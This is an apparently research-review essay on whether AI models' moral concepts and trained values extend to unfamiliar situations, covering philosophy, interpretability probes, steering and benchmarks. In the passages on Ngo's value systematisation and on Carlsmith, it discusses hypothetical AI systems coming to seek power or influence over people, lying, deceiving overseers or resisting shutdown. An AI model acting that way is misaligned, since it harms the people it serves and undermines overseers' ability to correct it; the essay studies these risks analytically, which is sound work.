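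Some defenders of principles also argue that if a wise person can reliably judge a full range of new cases, there must be a pattern to grasp, with a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters. Particularists can answer that moral wisdom is a skill. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that on Dancy's view people can develop a general competence from particular cases, with principles serving only as reminders of how a property can matter. Other particularists compare moral judgement with perception, since an experienced person can simply see that an act is unkind. But people can also see that a sentence is ungrammatical in this way, and grammar has rules. Fluent judgement therefore doesn't show whether there is a rule behind it, just as correct sums did not show which method a network used for modular addition.

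A more radical claim is that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts a concept applies to share nothing we could describe in non-moral terms. A network that learned from descriptions of acts would then have no general pattern to find. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that we apply words to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to values can explain any shapelessness there is. If so, moral concepts are no harder for a network in this respect than many ordinary ones.

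Particularism offers little reassurance about new cases. If there is no general pattern, a network has no rule it could extend from familiar cases to new ones. Some of those who think of moral wisdom as a skill also accept that it can fail in utterly novel circumstances, which is close to conclusion 5.

Intermediate views lead to more specific predictions. In his part of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity discusses "weak particularism", the view that some considerations always count in the same direction while others vary with context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rebecca Stangl thinks that vices always count against an act, but that a virtue such as mercy can make an act worse if it gets in the way of justice. On her view, a network could safely treat cruelty as bad in every context, but could not safely treat mercy as good in every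 context.

### Shard theory and human values

According to shard theory, human values depend on context. A shard is a set of influences on decisions that past rewards have strengthened, and it is most active in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred. For example, when a baby sips some apple juice, the sugar triggers an innate reward, and the brain reinforces whatever led to the sip. At first the baby reaches only for juice it can see. Once it has learned to keep track of objects out of sight, it also learns to turn around for juice behind it.

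Shard theorists explain adult values in a similar way. Most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Shard theorists say this is because people mostly learned to help others face to face, so the shard for helping is weaker when the child is out of sight.

If shard theory is true, premise 1 becomes more plausible for values, because people's values would consist of context-specific parts. But the conclusion looks less alarming, because most people are still fairly decent. On the podcast AXRP, Quintin Pope, a leading shard theorist, recommends that AI systems acquire values in the same way people do, as far as possible. He compares this with copying a painting. A camera reproduces the colours more exactly, but a painter's copy may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork, even if nobody thought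 to measure it.

However, the drowning child also illustrates the problem, because the change of context makes concern fade even though the need is the same. Critics add that people live among others of roughly equal power who notice and punish bad behaviour, while a much more capable AI system might not. Shard theorists correctly answer that developers control an AI system's rewards far more completely than anyone controls another person's, but this control helps only in situations that developers think to include.

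Pope also gives a reason to question premise 4, at least the part about AI systems creating strange situations. When people think about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they imagine firefighters carrying her out, not an explosion that throws her body clear. Most perverse plans don't occur to them in the first place. Models that learn from human text may generate plans in the same way, in which case the 1,000 plans in the calculation above would not be independent samples of all possible plans. This protection probably weakens if later training rewards any plan that scores well, however odd.

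### Whether good learners converge on the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure makes some concepts useful to almost any learner, so good learners converge on them. "Tree" is a plausible example. If "cruelty" is another, a capable model should learn much the same concept people have and apply it to new cases much as they do.

Beren thinks that value concepts are natural abstractions because they help explain how people behave, and he expects models to understand them better as they grow. Carlsmith adds that language models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, when those concepts can still shape the models' motivations. He also notes that interpretability researchers often find concepts that people recognise, though he warns of strong selection effects in this evidence. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is more confident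 still, arguing that we can now convey to a computer what our words mean and what we actually prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago.

These points count against conclusion 5, but mostly for familiar cases. Learners converge most reliably when they can test their concepts against observations. A model with a wrong concept of a tree, for example, will make false predictions about trees. But two models that agree about every ordinary case of harm could still disagree about whether deleting a copied mind harms anyone, and no observation would show which was right.

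Beren regards learning the right concepts as the easiest of three problems. The other two are training the model to pursue what those concepts describe and making sure the concepts remain reliable when the model, or someone trying to manipulate it, searches for their weak points. He considers human values messy products of language and culture, and doesn't expect a perfectly coherent system behind them. He thinks a model can learn them from examples, as it learns a language.

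### Reasoning through an unfamiliar case

People who meet an unfamiliar situation can stop and think. A language model can do something similar by working through in words whether the players of the party game agreed to be deceived. It might then reach a sensible verdict even if none of its internal detectors covers such games. The image classifiers in the pose experiments could not do this, so their results may underestimate what language models can do.

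Armstrong accepts that language models are good at discussing moral concepts, but worries that their reasoning depends on the description they start from. Someone can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central facts and dwelling on minor ones. A model that reasons perfectly from such a description will still reach a bad verdict.

He tried this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a disguised version of an old story. Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken as a counterexample. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener seizes one of "his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude recognised the story and suggested a plucked bird as a better counterexample, but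 did not consider that the pale fellow might be a plucked bird.

This is weak evidence of a gap in Claude's concepts, because "one of his fellows" nearly always means a person, and many human readers would probably have made the same mistake. One critic of Armstrong's test pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few words. Armstrong replied that better descriptions would fix this example but fail elsewhere.

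Reasoning also helps only if the model recognizes that a case needs it, which the example does not test. If the model initially classifies the fraud at the poker table as just another bluff, it may never check whether anyone agreed to it.

### Value systematisation

The previous objections assume that a model's values stay fixed once training has produced them. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) suggests that piecemeal values may later merge. Through value systematisation, an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare. He describes the process as "grokking values", by analogy with the networks that replaced memorised sums with a general rule.

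If this happened to a model, its values would no longer depend on which contexts training had covered. That could remove the gaps that worry us, but a general value can also be the wrong one. Ngo gives examples of both outcomes:

| Earlier values | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Human morality, cooperation with other AI systems | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting |
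| Curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |

Systematisation can also demote a value that seemed secure. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it helps. When judging the false statements in the table, this person would no longer consider whether the listener had consented. Ngo thinks this kind of change is hard to predict or detect. An unfamiliar situation might trigger it, in which case earlier tests would not reveal it.

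How far the process goes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of existing values. He expects AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they have more capacity and so less need to simplify. He also describes the opposite process, in which a model that values resources in general may come to value only money if it then trains only where money is the one resource available.

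A critic replying to Ngo asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would replace them with W. If W always leads to the same actions, the change makes no difference. If W sometimes leads to different actions, the agent should refuse the change, because the result would be worse as judged by X, Y and Z. At most, the agent would use W as a shortcut and keep checking it against X, Y and Z. The critic also doubted that training would produce the change, since people seem to systematise their values by doing moral philosophy.

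Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check against. An agent that values both honesty and kindness has no settled answer when they conflict, and may not know what counts as a lie. Adopting a broader value settles such questions, and in doing so changes what the old values mean. He compares this with Darwin, whose theory gave people a new and clearer idea of how an animal fits its environment. This is a good reply to the critic, but only where the original values are vague. Ngo accepts that the idea is speculative, and when he wrote he knew of no clear case in an AI system. If he is right about vague values, systematisation should change most in unfamiliar cases, where the earlier values gave no clear answer.

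### Armstrong on extending values

Armstrong thinks extending values to new situations is a distinct ability that alignment requires and AI systems do not yet have. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduces an earlier version of the idea with two examples. Physicists had to extend the concept of mass when they learned that special relativity is true, and someone who knows what hot dogs are may have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as one.

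*Value generalisation theory of change* describes the general problem as "model splintering". An agent's goals refer to features of its model of the world, such as money, people or happiness, not directly to physical reality. When the agent replaces that model with a better one, the old features may no longer refer to anything definite. An AI system that came to describe the world in terms of quantum fields would still have to know what "prevent human suffering" means.

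Armstrong argues that this is harder than generalising about facts. Scientists dropped the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful, and observation confirmed that they were right. An AI system meant to prevent suffering cannot drop the concept of suffering just because the concept is not useful in its new physics. It has to find a successor, and it cannot determine by experiment which successor is correct.

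He also doesn't think that people can avoid the problem with better definitions. Suppose we ask an AI system to act only on the uncoerced feedback of well-informed people. It can't tell them everything, so it must judge which facts matter, including whether the suffering of insects does. It must also judge what counts as coercion. "Do this or your child will die" is usually a threat, but it can also be an urgent and honest warning. Each judgement depends on the values that the feedback was supposed to supply.

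According to Armstrong, people handle such cases in roughly three steps. They notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual categories, work out which features matter, and then weigh those features. He thinks language models are good at the third step but poor at the first two. Standard classifiers don't even detect the poor fit. In a well-known example, a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow, because the wolves in its training photographs were standing on it. It went on classifying by background without any sign of uncertainty.

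Readers of Armstrong's proposal raised several objections:

- Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their values should extend to about as wide a range of situations as ours do. They would become uncertain mainly where people would too. Armstrong's answer is that a model may know what people would think best without acting on it.
- Models are worse than people at generalising, but people tend to exaggerate the difference, and current models generalise far better than earlier kinds of AI did.
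- It is unclear how anyone would verify that a model had generalised values correctly. Armstrong hopes for a theory of generalisation good enough to test for this and partly prove it, but he does not yet have one.

His case is also hard to disprove, as he partly acknowledges. He can count a model's failure on something new as evidence for his view, and if engineers then fix the failure with more training examples, he can reply that the case is no longer new. He admits that people who expect steady improvement can read the same history as evidence for their side. A fair test would need to use moral situations that nobody had used in training, settle the right answers in advance, and measure how performance changes as the situations become less familiar.

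Armstrong makes a good case that extending values differs from extending factual concepts, because experiments can't settle what a value should mean in a new setting. His claim that current models lack the ability is empirical, and a single trick question about a chicken does little to support it.

### How much error is tolerable

Even if value representations fail on some unfamiliar inputs, the failures may not matter much. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, especially on images designed to fool them, yet are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on images unlike their training data. He thinks AI motives could be similar. A system that pursued its own long-term goals with great power would need almost exactly the right values, but one that follows instructions needs only to reject options such as deceiving its overseers or resisting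 shutdown, on the inputs it actually meets.

This changes which failures to look for. An assistant that misjudges a white lie at dinner has an imperfect concept of honesty but endangers nobody, whereas failing to recognise a new way of deceiving its overseers could make an assistant dangerous even if its concept were otherwise excellent.

The comparison with classifiers is less reassuring when something selects inputs that fall in a model's blind spots. Ordinary photographs aren't selected this way, but a person trying to manipulate a model may look for such inputs, and the model's own search for effective plans may also find them. Carlsmith recognises that a model might find the nearest option its scruples fail to rule out, and that strange motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems smarter than people to refuse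 power if their drives are alien, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

### The evidence the argument still needs

Experiments on vision already support premise 2 reasonably well. Few people would deny the weaker form of premise 4, that AI systems will meet situations unlike their training, but it is less certain how often they will create such situations.

Premise 1 still needs evidence about moral concepts. A model might have separate features for hitting, humiliating and neglecting someone that all excite a later feature for cruelty, or it might represent cruelty in a more general way from the start. Premise 3 raises the question of where these representations come from, because a model will have seen a concept in far more contexts if it learned it from billions of sentences than if the concept appeared only in post-training. Conclusion 5 needs tests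 of behaviour as well as representations, because a model can recognise cruelty in a new setting and still act cruelly. The most useful tests would train a model to behave well in some situations, observe it in others that differ in known ways, and record whether it gives any sign that those situations are unfamiliar to it.

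## How language models represent moral concepts

A language model could recognise wrongdoing with a single feature that responds to every kind of wrong, or with separate features for wrongs such as cruelty, cheating and betrayal. The truth probes that worked on ethical statements do not show which it does, because they detected whether a moral verdict was correct, not what made the act wrong.

Researchers who study how language models represent moral concepts mostly take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory traces moral judgements to a few separate concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Other psychologists think that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm.

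### Collapse, isolation and integration

Suppose we train one probe per foundation to separate sentences about that foundation from neutral ones, and compare the directions that the probes find. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, distinguishes three possible results:

- **Collapse:** the directions are nearly identical, with cosines close to 1. The model detects that a text is about morality but doesn't distinguish one concern from another.
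- **Isolation:** the directions are at right angles, with cosines close to 0, and have nothing in common.
- **Integration:** the directions are distinct but share a part, so their cosines lie in between.

If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, we can write each direction as

wᵢ = √c s + √(1 − c) uᵢ,

where s is the shared part, uᵢ is specific to one foundation, and all of these have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

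This gives a rough prediction for unfamiliar cases. If a familiar act of cruelty moves the activations one unit along the care direction, its score on the care probe is 1. If a new kind of wrong that belongs to none of the foundations moves the activations only by the shared part of that step, √c s, its score on every probe is wᵢ · √c s = c.

| Geometry | Score for the new wrong | What is likely to go wrong |
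|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Near 1 | The model notices it but cannot tell what kind of wrong it is |
| Isolation | Near 0 | The model misses it, as if the act were harmless |
| Integration | c | The signal is weak, and a threshold set on familiar cases may miss it |

The calculation assumes that the new wrong contains the shared part, but that is what is in question for something as strange as deleting a copied mind.

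### Six moral directions in small models

Reblitz-Richardson trained such probes on three open base models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. Each foundation had 32 training pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one with similar length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, the six directions were integrated in a middle layer, where their average cosine was 0.26 and every two directions had a positive cosine.

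Any six probes that separate striking sentences from bland ones might have something in common. For comparison, six non-moral probes built in the same way, for properties such as sentiment, tense and grammaticality, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.013.

The choice of neutral sentences matters a great deal here. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Simple algebra shows why. Let aᵢ be the average activation for concept i and n the average for the neutral pool, all of length 1 and at right angles. The direction for each concept is then aᵢ − n, and for two concepts

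(aᵢ − n) · (aⱼ − n) = n · n = 1.

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine is 1/2 even though the concepts are unrelated. The moral probes did not have this problem because each foundation had its own neutral sentences.

The similarity between the foundations may still come from emotional charge rather than morality. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal tend to be upsetting, and sentiment was only one of the six non-moral concepts. A better control, which Reblitz-Richardson proposes but did not try, would use several kinds of emotional but morally neutral sentences.

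Thirty-two pairs are also very few for finding a direction in 2,048 dimensions. Retraining on resampled pairs gave similar directions in the middle and late layers, but using different sentences changed them considerably. Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions in the 7-billion-weight model from a separate set of published vignettes, using differences of averages. For the same foundation, the directions from the two sets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within one set were more alike, with an average cosine of about 0.4 or higher.

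Some of this contrast is an artifact of the method. Within each set, the foundations shared neutral sentences, the second set had only five vignettes per foundation, and ordinary cosines can understate how well two probes agree, as they did for truth. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive cosines as a sign that the foundation directions are real, but a general moral or emotional component would also make them positive. Ruling that out would require showing that the care direction from one set resembles the other set's care direction more than its fairness direction.

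### From plain statements to stories

In a small test of unfamiliar wording, Reblitz-Richardson applied the same probes, which were trained on plain statements, to short stories about moral dilemmas. For every foundation, the direction ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of pairs. But the authority and loyalty probes were close to chance when they classified each text separately using the thresholds from training, and the larger model did no better.

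Both results can hold at once. Suppose a probe scores moral statements 1 and neutral ones −1, so the threshold between them is 0. If it scores moral stories 4 and neutral stories 2, it ranks every pair correctly but classifies all the stories as moral. A system that monitors a chatbot has no neutral version of each message to compare it with, so it depends on the threshold.

### Dilemmas as combinations of foundations

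In one story, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If a model represented this dilemma as a simple combination of the two foundations, it could represent conflicts it had never encountered, much as the network trained on modular addition handled new pairs of familiar numbers.

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations, using 20 dilemmas per pair, and measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations:

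S = squared length of the part of w that lies in the plane,

where w is the dilemma's direction, with length 1. A value of 1 would mean that the dilemma is entirely a combination of its foundations. The average was 0.118 at each pair's best layer. Planes of two foundations not involved in the dilemma gave 0.044, and random directions gave about 0.001. The two foundations in each conflict contributed almost equally.

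The foundations contribute, but they leave about 88% of a typical dilemma's direction unexplained. The paper suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself. It also notes that much of the remainder may reflect style, because the dilemmas are stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements. Some of it must also be noise, since each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs. The result does not show whether a model can handle a new conflict by combining concerns it already represents.

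### Steering moral answers in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven larger base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and their chat versions. For each of five moral foundations, they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as someone laughing at a stranger who has dropped their groceries. They took the average activation on these scenarios and subtracted the average on about 200 breaches of social convention, which gave one vector per foundation. This baseline is stricter than neutral text because people misbehave in both sets.

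The researchers tested the vectors on natural language, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, the median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, even at the best layer for each foundation. These scores are above chance but far below the nearly perfect scores that moral probes reach on sentences like their training examples. Reddit posts are messy and their labels debatable, which explains part of the drop.

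Some layers also ranked the posts backwards. Averaged over the foundations, this happened in 33% of cases in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 4% in the chat version. But post-training made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues then added each vector to the activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. The added vector was at most 20% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed roughly linearly with steering strength. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked.

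This is good evidence that the vectors can influence answers, but the criterion was fairly easy to meet. The researchers tried every layer and, among those with a good linear fit, kept the one with the steepest slope. A good linear fit is also easy to get, because small changes to a network's activations often have nearly linear effects. The count also covers only each vector's effect on its own foundation. All five vectors share one baseline, which by the algebra above tends to give them a common part, so the care vector may also raise loyalty scores.

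The method failed or weakened in several places:

- In the chat version of Qwen3 30B, no layer met the criterion for care or authority.
- In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards authority had less than a fifth of the effect of steering towards care.
- A vector pointing from authority to care should make answers on a separate values questionnaire more benevolent and less traditional. Across six such predictions and 14 models, 76% of the changes had the right sign, where guessing would give 50%.
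- The same vector should have made the models describe their politics as more liberal, but it did so in only four of the 14. In the base version of Mistral 7B, all seven predictions were wrong.

Moral Foundations Theory puts care and fairness in one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Neither paper found this grouping. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in every model, while sanctity was separate in 12 of the 14. Fairness was usually closer to authority than to care. In Reblitz-Richardson's small models, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair. That experiment could hardly have confirmed the theory, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.1.

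### Are the foundations built from narrower cases?

Sparse autoencoders give weak evidence of case-specific detectors. Yu and colleagues found features close to the care vector in Llama 3.1 8B, some of which respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Steering with the ten closest features together changed the answers more than steering with the foundation vector did in 17 of 20 comparisons.

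These features look like the separate inputs to a union over cases, but nobody has found a later feature that they all excite. They could also be a product of feature splitting in the autoencoder. Their match with moral concepts is loose. One feature assigned to authority responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one assigned to fairness responds to discussions of the strength of evidence in medical studies.

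If later layers merged the moral foundations as InceptionV1 merges left-facing and right-facing dog heads, the foundations' directions should become more alike with depth. Reblitz-Richardson found almost no such trend. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.22 at the first layer, 0.27 at its highest and 0.26 at the last. This is weak evidence against merging across foundations, but it doesn't show whether the concept of care is formed by merging hitting, humiliating and neglecting.

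A simpler possibility is that the probes are detecting vocabulary, the verbal equivalent of a bag of parts. They were already 94 to 100% accurate at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine words. Such a representation would work when familiar moral words appear in a new setting but fail when cruelty is described in bland, administrative language.

The evidence is clearer on where these representations come from. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the smallest model early in its training on text. The average cosine between the foundations rose from 0.06 to 0.34 in the first 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the foundations slowly became more distinct. Yu and colleagues also found all five foundations in every base model they tested. Moral concepts therefore come largely from ordinary text, which makes large gaps less likely than if they came only from post-training.

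### When moral goodness affects grammar and price

A concept can also be too broad. A good deed, a good sentence and a good watch are good in different ways, but English uses the same word for all three. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models distinguish these kinds of value.

In one set of 68 sentences, moral and grammatical quality varied independently. One sentence describes donating a kidney to save a stranger's life, and other versions describe the same act with more and more grammatical mistakes. People rated the correct version 8.9 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10 and the worst version −7.0, but rated both around 9 for morality. Across all the sentences, the two ratings had a correlation of .05.

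| Who rated the sentences | Correlation between moral and grammatical ratings |
|---|---|
| People | .05 |
| GPT-3.5 | .58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .33 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .17 |
| GPT-4o mini | .12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .07 |

The last four models did not differ significantly from people. In the others, a sentence's moral content influenced its grammar rating, but not the reverse. GPT-3.5's moral ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's (.97) and were unaffected by grammar. Its grammar ratings followed people's grammar ratings (.70) but also their moral ratings (.56). Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.8 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

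Price estimates showed the same effect. Cho and colleagues included objects such as watches as background details in sentences about good and bad deeds, then asked Qwen what the objects were worth. Qwen's estimates correlated with the real prices at .78 when the objects appeared alone, but at only .24 when they appeared in the sentences. There, the estimates correlated with the morality of the deed at .73.

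To test whether moral information caused the confusion, the researchers removed the moral direction from the activations. In a second version, they subtracted the moral component twice, which reverses its sign (3 becomes −3). Both versions made Qwen's grammar ratings agree better with people's. For prices, the correlation with the real values rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. The improvement was substantial but incomplete, since the model did better still when given the objects alone. Removing the moral direction also lowered Qwen's agreement with people on a separate set of moral scenarios from .92 to .68.

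Here the model classifies cruel acts correctly, but its representations of other kinds of value, such as the quality of a sentence or the value of a watch, respond to those acts too. This is the opposite of a gap in its concept of cruelty, which would make it fail to respond to some cruel acts. More examples of good and bad deeds would not help. The training data would need cases where one kind of value is high and another is low, such as well-written descriptions of terrible acts, just as truth probes needed sentences containing "not".

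Base models also showed the overlap, so it does not come only from post-training. The overlap also fits Beren's suggestion that approval spreads between ideas that often occur together. Newer models may no longer have the problem, at least in their answers. But embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn text into lists of numbers for other programs to compare, still mixed moral value with grammatical value. This confusion would matter most in a system that weighs several kinds of value at once, because a likeable cause could make a bad plan look well designed.

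### The same dilemma in another language

Language models' moral verdicts vary with the language of the question, even though the models share many concepts across languages and translating a dilemma shouldn't change the right answer. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral questions in six languages. One set of questions came with judgements from native speakers of each language, so it needed no translation. The researchers scored the models with F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed answers and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score.

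| Language | Agreement with native speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models also did best in English on questions originally written in English. On a Chinese set, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, slightly ahead of English, Chinese and Spanish, so using the original Chinese gave no advantage.

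The reasons models gave varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the explanations from the best-performing model, Qwen3.5 27B. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were more common.

Two explanations fit these results, and they call for different remedies. The models may apply much the same moral concepts in every language but understand Hindi and Arabic less well, which would match the earlier finding that weaknesses lie mainly in turning words into shared concepts and back. Or they may understand the questions but apply norms from English text to communities that judge differently. In that case, their moral concepts are too invariant, because a question in Hindi may call for different norms. Comparing the same models on equally difficult non-moral questions in each language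 would help separate the two explanations.

### Moving a moral probe from one model to another

If different models represented morality in the same way, a probe trained on one might work on another. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. Each model reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, a third model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Huang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict this division from the reasoning model's activations. The table gives the KL divergence between the predicted and actual divisions, where lower is better.

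| Prediction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Average division for that step, without a probe | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The transferred probes did worse than simply predicting the average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the parts specific to each model dominate.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, so a probe trained on Llama would fail on a copy with renumbered neurons, even though the two networks would compute exactly the same thing. To compare two models' concepts, researchers would first have to match up their activations, for instance by fitting a map between them on ordinary text. In practice, a moral monitor still can't be copied from one model to another without retraining. The steering experiments on 14 models suggest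 that a method for finding directions transfers between models better than the directions themselves.

### From moral answers to conduct

In all these experiments, the models read, rated or discussed moral situations but never had to act in one. Steering that changes a questionnaire score might not change whether an assistant deceives someone to finish a task sooner. Yu and colleagues note that they did not comprehensively measure side effects that would matter in practice, such as changes in what a model refuses to do.

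A model's stated moral verdicts can also be unstable. Huang and colleagues took 40 pieces of moral reasoning from Llama and Qwen and challenged each in three ways. One was to tell the model that leading ethicists disagreed, after which it changed or modified its judgement 97.5% of the time. Another was to tell it that the opposite choice had better consequences, after which it did so in 80% of cases if its reasoning had switched between ethical theories and in 40% if it had kept to one. The sample is small, and changing a judgement in response to a new argument is sometimes reasonable. But the appeal to ethicists included hardly any argument, so a model can evidently represent a moral consideration and still abandon its verdict under slight pressure.

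Engineers can read a moral direction in a model without knowing how to improve the model's judgement. Huang and colleagues steered both models at the layers where their probes worked best. Before steering, each model was slightly more accurate when its reasoning kept to one ethical theory. Steering widened this advantage in Qwen and erased it in Llama. The comparison is rough because the steered models also ran at lower numerical precision. To connect moral directions with conduct, researchers would need to steer a model during a task in which it could do harm, and record what it does.

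## Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Language models learn a lot about right and wrong from ordinary text before anyone trains them to behave well. Training on examples of good conduct covers far fewer situations than that text does, and the examples usually fit more than one rule, as in the poker case. The rule a model learns affects what it does in situations its training did not cover.

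### A value and a surface trait that fit the same choices

The *Deep Value Benchmark* creates this kind of ambiguity on purpose. Each trial describes a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. The chosen tool always has the same value and the same surface trait, so either could explain the choices. A final question then separates the value from the trait.

In one trial, the user is choosing software to review contracts:

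| | Value | Surface trait |
|---|---|---|
| Examples: the user picks | Avoids harming people | Adapts to the user |
| Examples: the user rejects | Corrects past errors | Always works the same way |
| Final question: option 1 | Avoids harming people | Always works the same way |
| Final question: option 2 | Corrects past errors | Adapts to the user |

A model should predict option 1 if it has inferred that the user cares about avoiding harm, and option 2 if it has inferred that the user likes adaptive software. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta answered about 105,000 such questions and chose the option that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model scored below chance, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

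The low scores look like a failure to learn, but the examples contain nothing from which a model could learn the answer. Let V be the hypothesis that the user chooses by value, and T the hypothesis that the user chooses by trait. Both predict every choice in the examples, so by Bayes' rule

P(V | examples) / P(T | examples) = P(V) / P(T).

The examples do not change the odds. This fits the finding that the score barely changed with more examples, from 0.31 with five to 0.30 with 20 or 40. The benchmark therefore measures what models assume about users when the evidence is inconclusive.

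A single example that separates the value from the trait could change the prediction. Suppose a model starts with a 30% probability that the user chooses by value, and that users follow their real reason 90% of the time. If the user then picks a harmless tool that does not adapt, the probability rises to 79%, because the odds go from 0.3/0.7 (0.43) to 0.43 × 9 (3.86). Everyday choices usually include some cases like this, and the benchmark's designers accept that the perfect overlap between value and trait in their examples is a worst case. They also accept that the value is not always the reasonable guess, since someone buying contract software may well care more about how it works than about which moral duty it serves.

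Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. Telling the models to generalise the deeper value raised the score only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface traits. Yet the models could match options to values accurately when the researchers told them which values were involved. They seem to understand the values but have trouble working out which one explains a series of choices. People may have the same trouble. In a validation study, they predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so the study did not test whether they could work it out themselves.

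The task also requires a model to predict a user's preferences, not to act. A model could guess that someone likes adaptive software and still refuse to harm anyone. The result matters most for assistants that act on preferences they infer. For example, a patient may keep choosing doctors who explain the options carefully, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that inferred only a preference for family medicine would recommend the wrong doctors.

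### Learning from similar actions

How far a value extends also depends on which cases the learner treats as similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. People rated how similar the actions were, and scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. Similarity scores from 20 language models for the same pairs of actions correlated only weakly with people's similarity ratings, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.40.

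A simple learning program practiced on 25 of the 50 actions, using one model's similarity scores at a time. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose an action from a random selection and received a rating close to the one people had given that action. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The program predicts the rating of a new action from its similarity to known ones, much as in Perin and Deny's theory of rotated digits. With two known actions, rated y₁ and y₂, the prediction in a simplified case is

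ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d),

where c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and d is the similarity between the two known ones. Suppose the known actions are both wrong, with ratings of −2 and −4 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and d = 0.5. If c = 0.6, the prediction is −2.4. If c = 0.1, it is −0.4, so the program treats the new action as almost harmless. It has learned from the same two examples in both cases.

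The results fit this account. The table shows the correlation between performance on the 25 new actions and how human-like the similarity scores were. The last column uses only pairs of one familiar and one new action, the similarities that c stands for.

| What the program learned | All pairs | Familiar–new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
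| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
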